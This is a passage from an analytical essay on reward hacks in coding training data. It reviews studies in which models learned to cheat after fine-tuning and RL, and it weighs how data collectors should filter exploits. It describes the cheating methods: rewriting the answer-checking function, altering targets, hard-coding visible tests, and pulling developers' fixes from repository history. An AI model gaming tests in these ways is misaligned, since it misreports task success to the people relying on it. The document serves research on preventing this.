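Near misses should become rarer on hard competition problems too, but slow programs may not. Trying every possibility takes much less insight than finding an efficient algorithm, so a model can often write a slow program for a problem that it can't solve properly, and weak tests will accept it. The slow program is an honest attempt, but like an exploit, it stays available as correct solutions become rare. This would help explain the steep rise that He and colleagues found, although they don't report what fraction of the false positives were slow at each level.

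The two studies also cover different ranges of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that the model had solved in all eight attempts of an earlier batch. A hard task appears only if the model passes it at least once in eight attempts. The chance of this is 57% for a task with a pass rate of 10%, 8% at a pass rate of 1%, and 0.8% at 0.1%. The study therefore shows almost nothing about problems that the model solves less than about once in ten tries.

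Exploits could be a serious problem on exactly those tasks without affecting the shares in the study. Imagine that SWE-Gym's agents could see the tests and passed by an exploit in 0.1% of attempts on every task. (In reality they can't.) If there were always 26 accidental false positives for every 74 correct passes, the passing patches would divide up like this:

| Honest solve rate (s) | Correct | Accidental false positives | Exploits | Chance of any pass in eight attempts |
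|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 26% | 0.1% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 73% | 26% | 0.7% | 69% |
| 1% | 69% | 24% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 15% | 42% | 2% |

An audit that counted all false positives together would find a share of 26% in the top row of this table, 27% in the next row and 31% at a solve rate of 1%. That share would look almost flat, although the share of exploits had risen nearly fiftyfold. At a solve rate of 0.1%, exploits would be as common as correct patches, but with eight attempts per task, 98% of such tasks would have no passing patch to audit.

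## What a given share does to a model trained on the data

In one experiment, a hack share of 1.2% was enough to make some models cheat almost every time, but only after they had also gone through reinforcement learning with the same kind of tests. Wrong samples also do a milder harm, because a model learns less from them than from correct ones. Both harms affect how much work a collector should put into removing hacks and whether hard problems are worth keeping at all.

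### A share of 1.2% in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues had o4-mini write about 16,000 answers to their arithmetic problems and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. They could count the hacks without a judge because a program can check the arithmetic exactly. They left the hacks in and fine-tuned several models on the whole set.

Each model then went through reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 4,000 problems that were not in the fine-tuning set. It earned rewards for using the right format and for passing the tests, which it could still rewrite. For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on eight models without fine-tuning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, still learned to hack, while the other six got better at the actual task.

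Fine-tuning on the accepted set changed the outcome for some of those six:

| Model | Hacking after reinforcement learning alone | Hacking with fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80–90% at its peak in training, over 96% in the final test |
| Qwen3-8B | None | Same |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | Under 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Under 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | Near zero |

Khalifa and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 8B resisted, but suggest that its earlier training may have differed.

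Right after fine-tuning, all the models still had hack rates close to zero, so a collector who tested them then would have seen almost nothing wrong.

To test whether the hacks caused the cheating, rather than something else about fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the set and repeated the whole process with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

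Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from the hacks it was fine-tuned on. When it cheated, it nearly always rewrote the function that checks the answer, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without fine-tuning, instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

The cheating carried over to ordinary programming problems. After all the training, hacks made up 38% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions on HumanEval, compared with 3% for the original model. On the harder LeetCode problems, the share was 14%. Most of these hacks hard-coded the visible test cases, which the models had not practised on the arithmetic problems. A language model labelled the hacks, and its agreement with human readers was moderate to substantial.

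### More hacks in the same amount of data

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the hack share directly. They built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 samples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, then ran reinforcement learning on three small models. These are the approximate hack rates at the end:

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
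| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

A higher share of reward hacks in the data made hacking start earlier in all three models. It did not change Llama's final hacking rate, so cutting the share from 20% to 5% would only have delayed hacking in that model.

They conclude that the share of hacks is what matters. But every set had 2,000 samples, so a higher share also meant more hacks (100, 200 or 400), and this experiment can't separate the two effects. Comparing it with the first experiment gives their conclusion some support, at least for Llama 3.2 3B. That model cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 samples, but about 80% of the time after training on fewer hacks that made up a larger share (100 among 2,000).

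Oddly, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on a set with 5% hacks apparently made it cheat less. Without any fine-tuning, it ended up cheating about 60% of the time. The other 95% of the samples may have taught it enough arithmetic that it had less need to cheat.

### The same cheating on harder problems

The share was as low as 1.2% because o4-mini found the problems easy. About 97% of its samples passed. Multiplying 97% by 1.2% gives a hack rate, h, of about 1.2%, and the honest solve rate, s, was about 96%. If s had been 5% and h had stayed the same, the hack share would have been

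1.2 / (5 + 1.2) = 19%

This is close to the highest share in the experiment with 2,000 samples.

Holding h constant may be too optimistic here, because Khalifa and colleagues observed that o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Their counts imply that roughly a third of the samples without an honest solution were successful hacks, though this is a rough estimate because the original number of samples is rounded. If a third of the failures still turned into hacks at a solve rate of 5%, h would be about 30% and the hack share about 86%. The true share on such problems could be anywhere between the constant-h estimate and 86%.

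### What wrong samples cost in skill

A model may also simply learn less from a set that contains wrong programs. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a version of Qwen3-4B that solved 20.4% of 470 introductory programming problems on the first try. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,300 of its own solutions to other problems. They kept the number of samples and the set of problems the same in every run and changed only the precision (the fraction of correct samples). To lower it, they swapped in programs that had failed some tests, as if a faulty filter had let them through.

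The results are averages over 23 training runs at each level. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were exactly proportional to precision:

| Precision | Gain in percentage points | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The fit is very good. If hacks affect training like these wrong programs do, a set with a 5.7% hack share loses about 5.7% of its benefit, or 0.4 points out of 7.4. Qwen2.5-7B lost much more with a share of 1.2%.

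Hacks may affect training differently from these programs. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the model only on programs that had passed at least half of the tests but not all. It still gained 2.1 points, compared with 5.2 for a set of correct programs. The gain disappeared when they used wrong programs without selecting for quality. The model evidently learns something from a nearly correct program, but a program with two hard-coded answers contains very little that would help on another problem. Accidental false positives are therefore probably less wasteful than exploits.

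How strictly to filter also depends on the effect of throwing away good samples. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the correct samples for every problem and drew the same number of training samples from what was left. The score changed by only 0.03 points, whereas replacing a quarter of the samples with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. So a filter can reject many honest solutions with little harm to the model, as long as enough remain. This doesn't apply to a hard problem with a single honest solution, because rejecting that solution removes the problem from the set, and Zhou and colleagues kept every problem in.

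Including more problems helped when only correct programs could enter the set. Drawing 32 samples per problem instead of 8 then added 1.6 points, even though the set's final size stayed the same. With the filter whose accepted programs were only half right, the extra samples made no clear difference.

He and colleagues ran a similar comparison with less tidy results. They sampled five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B and chose 4,989 problems with at least one pass and one failure on their own tests. They then fine-tuned the model on one answer per problem, chosen in three ways, and tested it on 105 problems:

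| Training set | Solved on one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passing answers | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Failing answers | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random answers | 32.8% | 57.1% |

Training on passing answers gave the best results, but all three sets lowered the model's accuracy on a single try. The random set gave worse results than the set of failures, although it must have contained some correct answers. With only 105 test problems, a gap of one or two points may well be noise. Both studies used Qwen3-4B, but Zhou and colleagues' version initially solved only 20.4% of a set of introductory problems, so it may have had more room to improve. If a model already does well on the kind of problem in the training set, the benefit of clean data could be small or negative, so there is less to lose by discarding samples.

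### False positives in reinforcement learning

Training on the accepted set is often only the first stage, and the tests that filtered the set may supply the reward in a later one. Two 2026 papers analyze what happens when the tests make mistakes at that later stage. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues) finds that when the mistakes are random, whether GRPO learns depends on the gap between the chance that a correct sample passes and the chance that a wrong one does (t − f in the notation used earlier). Zhang and colleagues also report that *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues) finds that when the mistakes are systematic, rejecting correct answers mainly slows learning, while accepting wrong ones can stop it or make the model worse.

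Results about random noise offer little reassurance about hacks, because an exploit is a systematic error. Tests that pass only 1% of wrong programs overall have a large gap between t and f, but a program that rewrites the test file passes every time. For that type of program f is 100%, so the reward doesn't favor an honest solution over the hack.

Even for ordinary errors, the gap between the pass rates of correct and incorrect programs doesn't fully determine the effect on training. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO with rewards that wrongly failed a quarter of correct programs, and again with rewards that wrongly passed a quarter of incorrect ones. Although the gap was the same in both cases, wrongly failing correct programs disturbed the training signal more, the reverse of what they had found for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning just leaves a rejected correct program out of the training set, while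 reinforcement learning teaches the model to avoid it. The difference in scores on new problems was too small to distinguish from chance.

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of error on real software tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, three times per set, and measured the percentage of new tasks it solved on two benchmarks:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
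|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without those never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited set excluded tasks whose tests reject correct fixes, but had the same average difficulty as the original set. It improved the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points.

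The last two rows test the effect of false positives. The stricter tests rejected about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing, but scores changed by only 0.1 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, less than the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that false positives are harmless. The benchmarks use their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so a model could write fewer wrong patches without scoring higher. The stricter tests also covered only 143 of the 512 tasks, and three runs are too few to show that two sets are equally good.

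They also ran the stricter tests on patches from the model trained with the original tests, which avoids the first problem. The model trained with the stricter tests passed those tests only 0.4 points more often in one comparison and 1.8 in another. It had barely learned to avoid the mistakes that the new tests penalized, so a better benchmark might not have shown much either. This leaves open the effect of removing most false positives instead of a quarter of them.

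Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, report a clear benefit from stricter tests. Among 17,861 tasks, they found 5,351 on which a plausible but wrong patch could pass. They strengthened the tests on most of these and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the new ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

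During training, the model trained with the original tests appeared to be ahead. By step 250, it had solved 41% of its tasks in all eight attempts, compared with 29% for the model trained with the stricter tests. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong patches that the original tests let through. Someone choosing between the two sets of tests by pass rate would therefore have picked the worse set.

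The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because every task in Liu and colleagues' experiment had weak tests that they then strengthened, whereas only about a quarter of the tasks in the other study received new tests. But Liu and colleagues write that most of their comparisons use a single run. Repeated runs in Zhang and colleagues' study typically varied by one or two points on the same benchmark, so a gap of 3.6 points between two single runs is suggestive but not conclusive. Both experiments are also mainly about ordinary wrong patches, so neither measures the effect of training on exploits.

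Anyone measuring the effect of hacks should also use a benchmark that can't be hacked, because a model that learned to cheat from its training data could otherwise get a better score by cheating. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B 60 times on SWE-bench Pro tasks with the usual settings. It cheated in 19 runs, for instance by finding the developers' fix in the project's history, and solved 39 tasks. After they removed the history and blocked the internet, it solved 30 and they found no cheating.

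### When every hack has been removed

Removing the hacks worked in the Countdown-Code experiment, but a hack share of zero doesn't guarantee an honest model. In an informal experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and prompted it to pass the tests even if it had to treat some inputs as special cases. About 28% of its answers were hacks. The researchers removed all of them, using a language model as a judge and then checking by hand, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining honest answers.

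The model cheated less after training when the training examples included the original prompt, as one would expect. But when the researchers left out the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the training answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. The reasoning in one answer discussed adding a special case for a wrong test before settling on the correct program. Training on this reasoning without the prompt that had caused it may have taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and sometimes to act on those thoughts.

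The experiment was small, with 146 samples in the final training set. GPT-4o cheated more after training on these answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the training examples left out the instruction than when they kept it. The researchers think this is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, since it requires an unusual combination of prompts.

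The evidence suggests two precautions. A collector shouldn't gather samples with a prompt that encourages cheating and then train on them with a different prompt, even after removing every hack. Removing the hacks was enough in Countdown-Code, but the prompt there did not suggest cheating. An audit should also check the reasoning as well as the final code, because the reasoning may contain things the collector doesn't want the model to learn.

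### Whether to keep a hard problem's passes

Suppose a correct sample is worth 1 and a hack costs C. If a collector draws n samples on a problem and keeps every pass without checking it, the expected value is

ns − nhC

This is positive only if s/h is greater than C. The number of samples cancels out, so if a problem fails this test, drawing more samples won't help. (Stroebl and colleagues' best number of attempts depends on a similar penalty.)

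A collector can't observe s directly, but the pass rate is roughly s + h. The rule is therefore to keep a problem's unchecked passes only if its pass rate is above (1 + C) × h. With h at 0.1%, this gives:

| Cost of a hack (C) | Lowest acceptable pass rate | Highest acceptable hack share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 80 | 8.1% | 1.2% |

The experiments suggest very different values for C. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, the gain was proportional to precision, as if wrong samples neither helped nor hurt, which would make C about zero. But when they replaced a quarter of the correct samples with copies of the remaining ones, performance did not measurably drop, whereas replacing them with wrong programs lowered it by 2.6 points. Another correct sample adds little to a set that already has plenty, so a wrong sample can easily do more harm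 than a correct one does good.

Countdown-Code points to a much higher value of C. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on about 190 hacks and 15,400 honest samples, ended up worse at the task than it would have been without any fine-tuning. The hacks therefore outweighed about 80 times as many honest samples, which puts C above 80. The same hacks led to almost no cheating in Llama 3.1 8B. A high value is the safer assumption if the model will later go through reinforcement learning with tests it can exploit.

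For the 100 hard problems from the earlier example, with s and h both at 0.1% and 10,000 samples drawn per problem, the ratio s/h is 1, so the collector shouldn't keep unchecked passes if C is 10. The collector could instead cap the number of samples per problem, drop the problems, read the samples or use a stronger model. Assume that an auditor reads a problem's passes in random order until one seems honest, catches 95% of hacks and wrongly rejects 5% of honest solutions. Assume also that the stronger model has an s of 1% and the same h.

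| What the collector does | Honest samples | Hacks | Value if C = 10 | Value if C = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | −9,000 | −79,000 |
| Keeps one pass per problem | 50 | 50 | −450 | −3,950 |
| Drops the problems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads until one pass seems honest | 95 | 5 | +45 | −305 |
| Uses a stronger model, keeps one pass | 91 | 9 | 0 | −636 |
| Uses a stronger model and reads | 99.5 | 0.5 | +94 | +58 |

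Capping a bad problem reduces the damage but can't make the problem worth keeping, because it removes honest solutions and hacks in the same proportion. It is useful mainly as a precaution when the collector is unsure of h. The cap should apply only to hard problems, since capping easy ones too would raise the hack share of the whole set.

Dropping the problems takes no work and is the best choice if nobody can read the samples. But it discards all the honest solutions to the hardest problems, which may be worth more than other samples because the model has so few of them. Valuing them more has the same effect as lowering C. For flawed problems that no honest solution can pass, s is zero, so dropping or repairing them is always right.

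Reading takes about 200 samples here, or two per problem, and yields 95 honest solutions, but it requires an auditor who misses few hacks. An auditor who catches 95% of hacks improves the ratio of honest solutions to hacks 19-fold, because 95% of honest solutions get through but only 5% of hacks do. One who catches 90% improves it only 9.5-fold, just short of what is needed when C is 10. If C is 80, the auditor has to catch almost 99%.

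When C is 10, a stronger model that solves ten times as many of the problems only breaks even. If it also cheats twice as often, the result is a loss of 83. But with a stronger model, the auditor needs to read only about 115 samples instead of 200, and lets through about half a hack instead of five. When C is 80, using both the stronger model and the auditor is the only option in the table that beats dropping the problems.

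These values assume that every hack does the same amount of damage, which the runs with 2,000 samples contradict. Llama 3.2 3B cheated about as often after training with 100 hacks in its data as with 400. For a model like that, removing three quarters of the hacks would help much less than the formula predicts, and most of the benefit would come from removing the last few.
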